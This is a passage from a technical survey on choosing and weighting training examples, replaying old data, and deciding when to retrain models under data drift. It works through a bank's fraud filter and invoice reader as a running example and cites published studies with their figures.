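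The largest gain came from fine-tuning, where a network pretrained on ImageNet already handled many of the new images correctly after a few steps. The researchers used B = 48, b = 16 and a threshold of 2. The gain is a difference in speed, measured after about half an hour, and uniform training might have caught up later or done better with a different step size. Part of the gain may come from hardware, since a graphics processor can score a large batch more efficiently than it trains on a small one.

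*Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training* (Kutsuna, 2025) avoids the separate scoring pass by using moving statistics of each example's past gradients as scores. The method also estimates, from the selected batch alone, the size of a uniform batch with the same noise, then adjusts the step size to match. For the four payments with an average gradient of length 1, a selected batch of 16 would be equivalent to a uniform batch of 16 × 4.5/3 = 24. In tests on standard datasets, Kutsuna found lower variance and better accuracy than with earlier importance-sampling methods, with little extra computation. The approach suits fine-tuning less well than long training. If a run makes only two or three passes over the data, each example has at most two earlier gradients, and the model has changed since they were computed.

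### Picking examples with a high loss

The loss is an obvious substitute for the gradient norm because every forward pass already produces it. In *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017), written before they had the bound, Katharopoulos and Fleuret sampled examples in proportion to their loss. They also trained a small second network to predict each example's loss from its class and its last ten losses. On CIFAR-10, this made training about 30% faster than uniform sampling.

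Their 2018 tests were less favourable, with sampling by loss giving no speed-up on CIFAR-100 and slowing training on the pixel-by-pixel digits. This is because loss keeps growing as a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, while the gradient levels off. Suppose a filter gives the correct answer a probability of 10% for one payment and 0.1% for another. The loss is 2.3 for the first and 6.9 for the second, but the norm of the gradient at the output only rises from 1.27 to 1.41. Sampling by loss therefore draws the second payment three times as often as the first, although its gradient is only 11% larger.

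With the weights 1/(N · p_i), this mistake only adds noise. Without them, training has a different goal. The 2017 paper shows this by using weights of 1/(N · p_i^k), where k can be 1 or less. If p_i is proportional to L_i, the expected update is proportional to

Σ L_i^(1−k) ∇L_i

which is, up to a constant, the gradient of Σ L_i^(2−k). Setting k = 1 gives the ordinary average loss. Setting k = 0 removes the correction, and training then minimises the average squared loss. As k becomes more negative, training concentrates increasingly on the single worst example.

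One argument for doing this deliberately is that a model can reach a low average loss while ignoring a few rare cases, and emphasising the largest losses forces it to learn them. November's grocery frauds are rare and have a high loss under the old filter, so they would be drawn more often. But mislabelled payments have a high loss too. Suppose 1% of the bank's labels are wrong, with an average loss of 4, and the other 99% of payments have an average loss of 0.1. The mislabelled payments then make up 0.04/(0.04 + 0.099), or about 29%, of the draws. The loss alone does not distinguish them from new frauds, so the bank would need to check high-loss labels before training on them.

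### Weighting old data towards the new distribution

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each old example by its importance weight, which can depend on the label as well as the input. In the earlier example of covariate shift, the weights were 0.78 for domestic payments and 3 for foreign ones. A simple model cannot get every payment right, so these weights shift its errors away from foreign payments.

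A large neural network may be able to fit every training example, and then it has no such compromise to make. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this case by training networks to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but the effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes over the data. By then, the predictions of networks trained with different weights differed about as much as those of networks that differed only in their random starting point.

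There is a theoretical explanation for simple cases. When a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, gradient descent eventually approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. That boundary depends only on which examples are present and where they lie, so changing their weights has no effect on it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account that extends to deep networks.

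Several training choices affect how much influence the importance weights keep. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Permanently removing some examples from one class also changed the predictions, and weights meant to compensate did not restore the balance.

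Fine-tuning usually stops long before the effect of the weights fades. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the predictions of heavily weighted versions took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas fine-tuning typically lasts 3 or 4. A bank that fine-tunes briefly can therefore expect its weights to matter. But the strength of the correction then depends on when training stops, so a foreign payment with a weight of 3 may not have three times the influence on the finished filter. The bank should test several stopping points on recent labelled payments. Gradient-norm sampling avoids this problem because its weights are not meant to change the final model.

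The other difficulty is estimating the weights. For complex inputs such as images, this requires a network that extracts useful features, but a network trained on the old data may extract features suited to the old distribution. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, call this a circular dependency: the weights need a good model, and the model needs good weights. Their method, dynamic importance weighting, updates both together. It needs a small labelled sample from the new distribution. For each training batch, the simplest version works as follows:

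1. Compute the current model's losses on a batch of old examples and a batch of new ones.
2. Choose weights for the old examples so that their weighted losses have nearly the same distribution as the new losses. The method measures the difference with MMD, the distance used earlier to detect drift.
3. Update the model on the weighted old examples, then repeat with the next batch.

Because the new sample has labels, the method can respond to concept drift as well as covariate shift. A grocery payment that was labelled "genuine" in spring but would now be fraudulent should get a low weight.

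The benefit was small when only class frequencies had changed. Fang and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST with a fifth of the classes made 100 times rarer than the others, then tested on equal numbers of each class. Accuracy was 83.5% without weights, 83.3% with the true weights and 84.0% with dynamic weights, and varied by one to two points between runs. Even the true weights did not help, which is consistent with Byrd and Lipton's findings.

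The results were very different when 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels were replaced at random. Weights estimated directly from the images led to 44.3% accuracy, fixed weights based on a pretrained network's losses to 76.4%, and dynamic weights to 80.4%. Dynamic weighting probably gained more because it gave many mislabelled images weights near zero, which practically removes them from the training data however long training lasts.

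Dynamic weighting was slow because it solved a full optimisation problem for every batch. In *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) start from each example's previous weight and usually adjust it by a single small step. On one version of Fashion-MNIST, this cut the time per epoch from 23 seconds to 7 and lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 77.7%. It also made the method practical for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With 40% of the labels wrong, accuracy there was 57.7% without weights and 65.9% with the best version of the method. Training only on the 20,000 correctly labelled images used to guide the weights gave 11.6%.

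These experiments used artificial changes in class frequencies and artificial label errors. In both, the old data still contained correctly labelled examples of every class. As in accuracy estimation, weights cannot make up for kinds of payment missing from the old data.

### Counting the cost of selection for language models

Teams that fine-tune language models often have far more examples than they can practically train on. They score the whole pool once, keep the highest-ranked examples and discard the rest, which amounts to giving each example a weight of one or zero. Many scores measure how closely an example resembles a small target set, such as recent customer questions. Selecting by these scores shifts training towards the target distribution, much as reweighting does. Other scores are higher for text that the model predicts badly, so selecting by them is a form of high-loss picking.

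Studies of such methods often compare models trained on equally many examples and leave out the cost of choosing them. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, count it. They look for the subset S that gives the best performance subject to

cost of training on S + cost of scoring the whole pool ≤ budget

The table applies their cost estimates to a team that trains for one epoch on a tenth of its pool. The last column shows how much of the pool the team could have trained on for the same money if it had chosen examples at random.

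| Score | Cost per example, in forward passes | Equivalent random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Shared keywords (BM25, a standard search formula) | About 0 | 10% |
| Similarity according to a small embedding model | Slightly above 0 | Just over 10% |
| Perplexity | About 1 | 43% |
| Similarity of gradients | About 3 | 110% |

Scoring by gradients thus takes as much compute as training on the entire pool once, if the same model is used for both. Some methods also have to train a model before scoring. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) includes this training when it counts compute, and it also treats a gradient as three forward passes.

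Yin and Rush trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 2.5% to 100% of a pool of instructions and answers. They tested the models on factual knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. LESS, which selects examples whose gradients resemble those of the target set, was the best method when they counted only the compute used for training. When they also counted the compute used to score examples, selecting with keywords or small embedding models worked better for models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Perplexity and LESS worked better only for 70-billion-parameter models, when a 7-billion-parameter model scored the examples.

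From these results, Yin and Rush estimate that the trained model should be about five times as large as the scoring model when selecting by perplexity, and ten times as large when selecting by gradients. At those ratios, selecting a tenth of the pool and training on it takes as much compute as training on a random 17% of the pool for perplexity, or 20% for gradients. The ratios are extrapolated from fitted curves and may differ for other data.

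A team can also spread the compute used for scoring over several models. When Yin and Rush reused the same gradients to select data for different tasks, LESS matched the best low-compute methods at 10 tasks and beat them at 20. Reusing gradients might also save compute in regular retraining, though Yin and Rush did not test this. As long as the scoring model stays the same, the team could store the gradients of old examples and compute new ones only for recent data and the current target set.

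The compute needed to score examples can outweigh a small gain from selecting them. *PPL-Factory* (2026) selects mathematics problems by how well a model predicts their reasoning and answers. It tested a model with 1 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on the selected 10% gave a score of 36.3%, compared with 35.9% for a random 10%. But a random 30% gave 36.6%, and for a single epoch it would have taken less compute, at 0.9 forward passes per example in the pool instead of 1.3 including scoring. The selected 30% gave 39.4%. With 1,319 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so only the gain from selection at 30% is large enough to take seriously.

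Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* that the ranking of selection methods changed when the pool was larger. They selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, first from a pool of 200,000 and then from one of 5.8 million. The table shows average scores for a 7-billion-parameter model. RDS+, one of the methods, compares examples using the internal activations of the model to be trained.

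| Method | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| Small embedding model (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Too expensive to run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

Picking the examples with the highest perplexity did much worse than choosing at random. It did even worse with a larger pool, perhaps because there were more examples that were unpredictable only because they were unusual or badly written. RDS+ improved as the pool grew because there were more examples close to the target.

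RDS+ needs a forward pass for every candidate, so its value depends on how much training follows. If all examples are equally long, scoring 5.8 million of them takes almost 100 times as much compute as training on 10,000 for two epochs. Ivison and colleagues found that the scoring was worth the compute only when they selected about 326,000 examples or more. At that size, training on the RDS+ selection worked about as well as training on the whole pool. Again assuming equal lengths, selection and training together took about 22% as much compute as training on the whole pool.

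The choice of target set can matter more than the scoring method. Ivison and colleagues repeated the selection with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and another large pool. RDS+ averaged 76.1 with target examples from the seven test tasks, but only 67.3 with examples from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts. Balanced random selection averaged 74.7. The Arena Hard prompts had worked well with the earlier model and pool. A target set collected before a drift could be similarly mismatched, so a team should build it from recent inputs.

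## How selection rules compare on drifting data

Most rules for selecting training examples come from research on fixed datasets. The bank's data grows every month, and the older data gradually goes out of date. The bank therefore has to decide how much of its past data to train on before it applies any selection rule.

### How far back the training data should reach

*Modyn* (Böther, Robroek and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source system that retrains models on growing datasets. The system can train on all past data, only the data since the last update, or a sliding window that covers the last few updates.

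The choice has a large effect on how much compute retraining takes. Suppose the bank retrains every month for two years and each month brings the same number of labelled payments. Counting one epoch per retraining, it processes 24 months' worth of payments in total if it uses only the newest month, 129 with a six-month window, and 300 (1 + 2 + … + 24) with all past data.

A longer window also dilutes recent changes. At the last update, the newest month makes up 4% of all the data and 17% of a six-month window. If thieves began using small grocery payments that month, the full window contains 23 earlier months in which such payments were almost always genuine, so the filter learns a mixture of the old and new patterns. Dilution matters less under covariate shift, because the old labels are still correct.

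Fine-tuning on a short window can make the model forget patterns that are rare in that window. When the bank fine-tunes the filter on November's payments alone, training reduces the loss on those payments by changing parameters, including some that the filter uses for holiday payments in August. Few such payments occur in November, so errors on them barely raise the training loss, and the filter does worse the following August.

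Replay is a compromise that mixes older examples into the new training data. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) point out that drawing evenly from all stored examples is inefficient, because the chance of drawing a new one shrinks as the store grows. Instead, they fix the share of old examples in each batch. With 25% replay, a batch of 64 contains 48 new examples and 16 random old ones. Training on every new example once then takes a third more compute than it would without replay, and 50% replay doubles the compute.

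### Modyn's selection experiments

Böther and colleagues used their system to compare rules for choosing part of the new data. Every example already had a label, so the rules could save training time but not labelling. The system updated each model once for every year of data, fine-tuning the previous version for five epochs on the examples that had arrived since the last update. The rules fall into four groups:

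- Uniform sampling draws one random subset and uses it in all five epochs. A class-balanced version evens out the classes.
- RS2, short for repeated random sampling, draws a fresh random subset for every epoch.
- Uncertainty rules pick the examples with the highest entropy, the smallest margin or the least confident prediction.
- Two rules sample by loss or by gradient norm. The second, called DLIS, is the importance sampling of Katharopoulos and Fleuret.

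The budget applies to each epoch, so with 1,000 new examples and a 50% budget, every epoch trains on 500. The uncertainty, loss and gradient rules run the current model on each incoming batch and keep part of the batch.

The Yearbook dataset contains school portraits from 1930 to 2013, which a small convolutional network classifies as men or women. The training set has 33,431 images, or about 400 a year. Training on all new data gave an average accuracy of 92.3% over three runs. With half the data, selecting by entropy gave 91.4%, and the other two uncertainty rules gave 91.2%. RS2 reached 88.8% when it drew without replacement and 88.4% with replacement. Sampling by loss and DLIS both did worse than uniform sampling.

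The three uncertainty rules are equivalent for two classes, so entropy's lead of 0.2 points is presumably noise. All three beat RS2 by much more than that with the same number of updates. RS2 without replacement works through the whole dataset in random order, so training on half the data per epoch for five epochs amounts to training on all of it for two and a half. It left no images out, but it lost 3.5 points because it trained for less time.

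Böther and colleagues found that DLIS lost accuracy during the 1970s, when the portraits changed most, perhaps because of new hairstyles. Its importance weights are a likely cause of the loss, because they cancel the extra influence that difficult portraits would otherwise gain. Uncertainty rules make no such correction, so they give ambiguous portraits more influence on training, which probably helped the network adapt to the new styles.

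The second dataset consists of Wikipedia photographs, each to be classified as one of 6,404 landmarks. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet. They counted a prediction as correct if the right landmark was among the model's top five guesses. Training on all new data gave 51.5% top-five accuracy.

| Rule | Half of the new data | A quarter |
|---|---|---|
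| Smallest margin | 44.0% | 32.6% |
| DLIS | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| RS2 | 43.0% | 33.6% |

Entropy and least confidence, which did very well on Yearbook, fell behind RS2 with half the data. With a quarter of the data, DLIS led by 0.1 points, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. With an eighth, uniform sampling, RS2 and DLIS all scored about 23%.

These comparisons leave out the compute used for selection. Scoring every example and training on half takes the equivalent of 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 forward passes per example, compared with 3 for training on everything. The same compute would be enough to train on a random 83% of the data. Interpolating between the RS2 and full-data results suggests that such a subset would reach about 91% on Yearbook, about the same as entropy, and about 49% on the landmarks, well above the best result from training on half.

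### Why the ranking changes

Böther and colleagues relate the results to the kind of drift. Yearbook shows covariate shift because the look of the portraits changes while the two classes stay the same. The existing network still classifies most new portraits easily, and the ones it is unsure about are likely to show what has changed.

The landmark data shows label shift. Many landmarks are common in one year and rare in the next, probably because Wikipedia users upload pictures of a landmark in batches. A model fine-tuned on last year's landmarks has high uncertainty on most of this year's, so its uncertainty is a poor guide to which photographs are informative. The dataset also has only about 56 photographs per landmark over the whole period. A rule that mostly selects photographs of a few confusing landmarks may leave others with hardly any examples, while a random subset covers landmarks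 roughly in proportion to their frequency.

The kind of drift cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the margin rule led RS2 on half of the landmark data and trailed it on a quarter under the same drift. The two datasets also differ in their networks and numbers of classes, so two experiments are not enough to separate these causes.

All the accuracies above are for what Böther and colleagues call the "currently trained" model. When tested on photographs from 2012, for example, this model has already been trained on other photographs from 2012. The "currently active" model, the one that would have been in use at the time, was trained only on data up to the end of 2011. Its accuracy on the landmarks was much lower because each new year brought different landmarks. The experiments therefore compare subsets by accuracy on data from the same year as the latest training data, which does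 not establish which subset would serve a bank best in the month after an update.

### Random subsets when selection time counts

Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, counted the time spent on selection. They compared 11 rules on four image datasets, using the same network and training recipe. They tested eight time budgets on each of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and every method could use the best combination of subset size and epochs that fit the budget.

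None of the sophisticated rules performed best at any of the 16 budgets. On CIFAR-10, class-balanced random sampling was best at the two smallest budgets, training on all the data for fewer epochs at the next five, and RS2 at the largest. On Tiny ImageNet, either RS2 or training on all the data was best at every budget. On ImageNet, with about 18 hours on a GPU, training on all the data for fewer epochs gave 66.2% accuracy, a class-balanced random subset 65.8%, and Herding 64.1%. Herding picks examples whose average embedding matches that of their class, and it took 5.45 hours before training could begin.

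When selecting a tenth of Tiny ImageNet, Herding beat random selection by 3.9 points of accuracy but took 2.65 times as long. Training on a random 14% would have matched its accuracy, and a model could have been trained on a random 30% in the time Herding took. Choosing a smaller subset barely reduces selection time, because at least 95% of that time is spent scanning the full dataset.

Rules that keep only the hardest examples did very badly when the subset was small. One of them, EL2N, scores examples with the same quantity as Katharopoulos and Fleuret's gradient-norm bound, but keeps the highest-scoring ones and applies no weights. Training on the 5% of CIFAR-10 that it selected gave 15% accuracy, while the worst of 30 random subsets gave 55.5%. When the subset contained at least half of the data, a rule that favours hard examples often ranked first, not counting the computation needed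 for selection. This agrees with the results on Yearbook, where uncertainty rules did well with half the data.

Liu and Han also corrected nine errors in a widely used code library. One error made Herding pick the farthest example instead of the nearest, which lowered its accuracy by 5.9 points in one test. Comparisons based on the old code may therefore be unreliable. The new benchmark is also of limited use to the bank because its data does not drift. A random sample of old and new payments represents the whole pool, but the bank wants a filter that suits next month's payments.

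### Selecting for the most recent users

A study from Spotify gives the best evidence that selection can help under real drift. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) uses the listening histories of about 10,000 people from 2015 to 2025. The researchers trained a model on data up to the end of 2021 to predict which track or podcast a person will play next. They then updated it every six months with 20% of the new histories and tested it on the following six months, as in deployment.

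Their best method selects histories in three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the last item in each new history.
2. Score the history by how closely its gradient resembles those of 100 random histories from the most recent month.
3. Draw histories in small batches, favouring high scores. After each batch, lower the scores of histories similar to those just drawn.

The table shows how much of the NDCG@50 gap each method closed between no retraining and retraining on all new data. NDCG@50 is higher when the correct item ranks nearer the top of the model's 50 best guesses.

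| Choice of 20% | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 38% | 42% |
| Similar embeddings | 55% | 61% |
| Similar gradients, with diversity | 72% | 78% |

The methods in the last two rows differ in how they draw histories as well as in how they score them, so gradients may not account for all of the difference in their results.

Scoring took little compute, about as much as one epoch of training, and the Spotify researchers trained for 50. Even ignoring the older data in the training set, scoring everything and training on 20% takes no more compute than training on a random 22%. The rules that Liu and Han timed needed more compute because most of them required training a scoring network first, often for 40 epochs. However, the Spotify researchers did not test the strongest baseline from that benchmark, which is training on all the data for fewer epochs. Training on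 all the new histories for 10 epochs would have taken about as much compute as training on 20% of them for 50.

Matching the latest data can also hurt performance if the model then goes without updates. In another test, the researchers trained on a tenth of the data from before 2022. Selecting by similar embeddings gave 82% of the full-data score in the first week of 2022, compared with 76% for random selection. Over the whole year, random selection did better, with 93% compared with 86%. The narrower selection probably suited listeners' habits in the latest month but left out others that became useful later.

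### Updating language models with new text

Language models also go out of date, and they are especially expensive to retrain from scratch. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested how far continual updates can replace retraining from scratch. They used 114 monthly collections of web pages from between May 2013 and July 2024. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens (pieces of words) from the first month, then on another 330 billion divided equally among the remaining months.

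With replay, half of each month's training tokens were new and the rest came equally from all earlier months. A second version of replay drew equally from every month so far, including the newest. Some runs also lowered the maximum learning rate from month to month, so that later updates changed the model less. The alternative was to train seven models from scratch, one about every two years.

The table shows how much higher the updated model's perplexity was, on average, than that of a model trained from scratch at the end on all months. A negative number means the updated model did better.

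| Training | Earlier months | Month of the update | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 8.5% | −1.1% | 15.6% |
| New text only, falling learning rate | 6.0% | −0.2% | 16.0% |
| Half new, half replayed | 0.7% | 0.7% | 16.3% |
| Half new, half replayed, falling learning rate | −0.2% | 1.6% | 16.6% |
| Equal share for every month | 0.1% | 4.5% | 17.8% |
| Retraining from scratch every two years | −0.3% | 3.8% | 17.7% |

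Training the model further on a mix of half new text, with a falling learning rate, practically matched repeated retraining on earlier months and beat it on current and later ones. It used 440 billion tokens, while the seven separate models used 1.16 trillion, 2.6 times as many. Reusing the model reduced the number of tokens needed, but the result also depended on the amount of training. With 220 billion tokens, the same method had 2.5% higher perplexity on earlier months than repeated retraining.

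Replay mainly preserves performance on older text. Training on new text alone gave the lowest perplexity on current and future text, so it is the better choice when only that text matters. Giving each month an equal share of the training text is a poor choice for a long series of updates, because by the last month less than 1% of the text is new.

The best amount of replay also depends on the subject, because old web pages contain plenty of useful mathematics but nothing about software that did not yet exist. When Li and colleagues added 50% replay at an unchanged learning rate, perplexity on mathematics questions from the month of the update fell from 3.0% above the reference to 0.8% below it. On the documentation of NumPy, a long-established programming library, perplexity fell from 7.3% to 3.9% above the reference. But on the documentation of PyTorch, a library released in 2016, it rose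 from 0.2% below the reference to 3.3% above it, and on programming questions from Stack Overflow it rose from 4.6% to 6.7% above the reference.

Abbes and colleagues studied a more abrupt change, training models on English, French, German, Arabic and Japanese in turn, with 100 billion tokens of each. They found that 25% replay was a better use of compute than a larger model, but 50% was not. In one version, they also moved the parameters nine-tenths of the way back to their values 500 batches earlier, and repeated this every 500 batches. This favours changes that help with both old and new text, and it made learning more stable with almost no overhead.

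Replaying a fixed share of old data gives text the model remembers well as much training as text it is forgetting. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead makes old and new examples compete for places in each batch. A new example's score is its current loss minus its loss under a reference model already trained on the new subject. An old example's score is its current loss minus its loss before the updates began. Suppose a new legal document has a loss of 2.4, compared with 2.1 under the reference model, and an old web page's loss has risen from 1.5 to 1.9. The scores are 0.3 and 0.4, so the web page takes priority. Selecting examples by high loss alone tends to pick garbled text. Subtracting a reference loss avoids this because garbled text has a high loss under both models and scores close to zero.

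On legal text, with a 12-billion-parameter model, this method reduced forgetting by 43% compared with 10% fixed replay, while the model learned the new material equally well. Forgetting was measured as the rise in loss on general text, which was 0.071 with this method and 0.125 with fixed replay. The team does not have to choose a replay share, but it must first train the reference model. It must also score two candidates for every example it trains on, which adds about two-thirds to the compute for each step. Thede and colleagues gave the methods equal numbers of training tokens, not equal compute, so the 43% reduction does not account for this extra work.

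### Updating only some of the parameters

A team can also limit which parameters an update changes. *Staying Alive* (Hammond, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2025) tests this with small neural networks that predict the behaviour of physical systems. After each new measurement, the method adjusts only the parameters with the largest loss gradients. It calculates each adjustment with a Kalman filter, which multiplies the latest prediction error by a factor for that parameter. The factor is larger if the parameter's value is uncertain and strongly affects the prediction. The table shows mean squared errors after normalisation.

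| System | No updates | Fine-tuning all parameters | Kalman filter, all parameters | Kalman filter, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor, 419 parameters | 0.736 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Simulated diabetic patient, 1,574 parameters | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.012 | 0.032 |

For the reactor, the errors for updating 1%, 5% and 100% of the parameters agree to five digits and the running times are almost the same, so the selection may not have taken effect in those runs. The results for the patient model are more believable. Updating 5% of the parameters cut the time per update from 0.47 to 0.29 seconds but left a much larger error. In a refinery model with 9,247 parameters, the 5% version was slightly less accurate than the full one for four of five simulated faults and more accurate for the fifth.

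The method would be hard to apply to large networks because the filter tracks the covariance of every pair of parameters, which already means about 85 million numbers for the refinery model. Hammond and colleagues also measured only current accuracy, so their results do not show whether partial updates reduce forgetting. Frequent updates also make a broken data feed more dangerous. One refinery fault was a flow sensor that gradually went wrong, and the updated model learned to predict its false readings.

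## Deciding when retraining is worth its cost

To choose a retraining schedule between weekly and never, a team has to weigh the expense of updates against the harm from an outdated model's errors, with both expressed in the same unit.

### The costs and the objective

The bank's invoice reader handles 10,000 invoices a week. Suppose each misread amount costs $1 to correct and one retraining costs $5,000, made up as follows:

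- Labels: staff check 4,000 recent invoices at 50 cents each, which comes to $2,000.
- Computing: $500.
- Validation: testing and approving the new model takes $1,500 of staff time.
- Release risk: about one release in 50 goes wrong and costs $50,000, an average of $1,000 per release.

The cost of retraining includes only expenses that the bank would avoid by keeping the old model. If the bank would label some of these invoices for its accuracy audit anyway, the cost of labeling them doesn't count.

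Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, combine the cost of retraining and the cost of errors in one objective. Let c be the cost of one retraining, e the cost of one error and N the number of predictions per period. The cost ratio is

α = c/(eN)

For the bank, α = 5,000/(1 × 10,000) = 0.5, so one retraining costs as much as misreading half a week's invoices. If a schedule has R retrainings over T periods, its total cost is

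eN · [αR + Σ E(r_t, t)], summed over t = 1 to T

where r_t is the period of the latest retraining up to t, and E(r_t, t) is the error rate in period t of the model trained then. The best schedule minimises the part in brackets. The formula applies equally to fine-tuning and to training from scratch, which differ only in c and in the resulting error rates.

### A break-even example

Suppose the reader's error rate rises by one percentage point for every week since its last retraining. A freshly trained model also makes some errors, but these are the same under every schedule, so the bank can leave them out. If it retrains every k weeks, the additional error is 0 points in the first week, 1 in the second and k − 1 in the last. One point costs $100 a week, so the average weekly cost is

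5,000/k + 50(k − 1)

The best interval is approximately

k = √(2α/0.01) = √100 = 10 weeks

At that interval, the bank each week spends $500 on retraining and loses $450 to additional errors, for a total of $950. If the model decays at a different rate, the team replaces 0.01 with the rise in error per period. Because of the square root, quadrupling the cost of retraining only doubles the best interval.

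The bank does not need an exact value of α, because an error of a factor of two raises the weekly cost by only 6% or 7%. If the bank overestimated α by that much, it would retrain every 14 weeks and pay $1,007 a week. If it underestimated α, it would retrain every 7 weeks and pay $1,014.

Data selection makes each retraining cheaper. Suppose the bank labels 1,000 well-chosen invoices instead of 4,000, which cuts the cost of a retraining to $3,500. If the model is as accurate as before, the best interval in whole weeks is then 8, at about $788 a week. If selection adds 0.9 points of error, as the entropy rule did on the school portraits in the Modyn experiments, the total rises by $90 to $878 a week, still below the $950 without selection. Each added point of error costs $100 a week, so selection saves money only if it adds less than about 1.6 points. It reduces only the labelling and computing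 costs, so each retraining would still cost at least the $2,500 for validation and release risk.

Label delay makes every schedule more expensive. If labels arrive four weeks late, even a newly trained model is four weeks out of date and costs $400 a week in extra errors. As long as errors rise steadily, this added cost is the same for every schedule, so the best interval is still ten weeks.

Whether to retrain after a sudden change depends on how long the change will last. If a new invoice layout raises the error rate by two percentage points and the rate then stays level, retraining saves $200 a week and takes 25 weeks to recover its $5,000 cost.

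A model that the bank will soon replace may not be worth retraining at all. Regol and colleagues give an upper limit on the number of retrainings in the best schedule:

R ≤ T − √(α/L)

L is the largest difference in error, in any period, between models trained one period apart. In the example, L is 0.01 and the square root is about 7.1, so the formula rules out retraining if the reader has eight weeks or less to run. This limit is loose, since a direct calculation shows that even one well-timed retraining is worthwhile only if at least 14 weeks remain. The formula is also slightly wrong when the retraining cost is close to zero, because the best schedule is then to retrain every period, which the formula never allows.

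Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl proposed in 2015 that teams judge updates by their return on investment, comparing the gain in performance with the resources spent. Regol and colleagues point out that this framework assesses retraining decisions but does not include a method for making them. A positive return also does not show that the timing is right. If the bank pays $5,000 to retrain every 8 weeks, each retraining removes 8 points of error for 8 weeks and saves $6,400. Retraining every 10 weeks would still be $25 a week cheaper. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) extends the comparison of costs and gains to alerts and rollbacks, each with its own cost.

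### Fixed schedules

The simplest algorithm is to retrain every k periods. It needs no drift detector, and staff can plan for each retraining. A team can calculate k as above or test several values on past data.

Studies of sales forecasting suggest that many teams retrain too often. In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) tested ten types of model, each trained on many products at once. The data contained 28,298 series of daily sales at Walmart and 15,053 series of weekly sales by online sellers. The retraining schedules ranged from every new observation to never. Retraining less often maintained accuracy and reduced computing costs.

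Frequent retraining can also make forecasts unstable, meaning that the forecast for a given date keeps changing as that date approaches. A shop may then have to revise its orders, which adds to the cost of retraining. In a second study, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), Zanotti found that less frequent retraining preserved stability and often improved it. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026) applies a similar cost test to changing the form of a forecasting model.

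These results may not apply to other kinds of model. Sales forecasting models take recent sales as inputs, so their forecasts can follow a rise in demand even when their parameters stay fixed. The admission model at the Australian children's hospital, described earlier, depended much more on retraining.

### Detector triggers

A detector trigger starts retraining when the data or errors change:

1. Run a drift detector after each prediction or batch.
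2. If it raises an alarm, check that the retraining budget is not used up and that no other retraining is in progress.
3. Retrain on recent data and release the new model.
4. Reset the detector and continue.

The detector's threshold controls false alarms but is not directly connected to α, so the same alarm triggers retraining whether an update costs $50 or $50,000.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared triggers with a fixed schedule in 3,933 simulated runs. Each artificial stream had 10,000 examples, and the relation between inputs and labels changed halfway through. Each policy could retrain up to 5, 10 or 20 times, and a new model took 11 to 520 steps to come into use. The table shows average accuracy after the change for a linear classifier that stayed fixed between retrainings. The error trigger started retraining when the recent error rate exceeded a threshold, and the ADWIN trigger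 used the adaptive window described earlier.

| Policy | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error trigger | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN trigger | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule was clearly best for abrupt and gradual drift. The triggers did better when the old and new relations alternated every 1,000 steps, but the error trigger's lead over the schedule was not statistically significant.

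The error trigger may have lost mainly because of its settings. It fired when the error rate over the last 200 predictions exceeded 27%, while the normal rate was 23.8%. The standard error of a rate measured on 200 predictions is about 3 points, so chance would often push it over the threshold. When new models came into use almost immediately, the trigger used up its retraining budget before the abrupt drift, and its accuracy afterward was 49.3%. With the 520-step delay, each pending update blocked further false triggers, and accuracy rose to 71.7%, slightly above the fixed schedule's average. A minimum gap between retrainings might therefore have removed much of the schedule's advantage.

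Delay can also disrupt a fixed schedule. If the bank plans to retrain every 500 steps but each update takes 520, it has to skip every second retraining and completes only about 10 of the 20 it planned.

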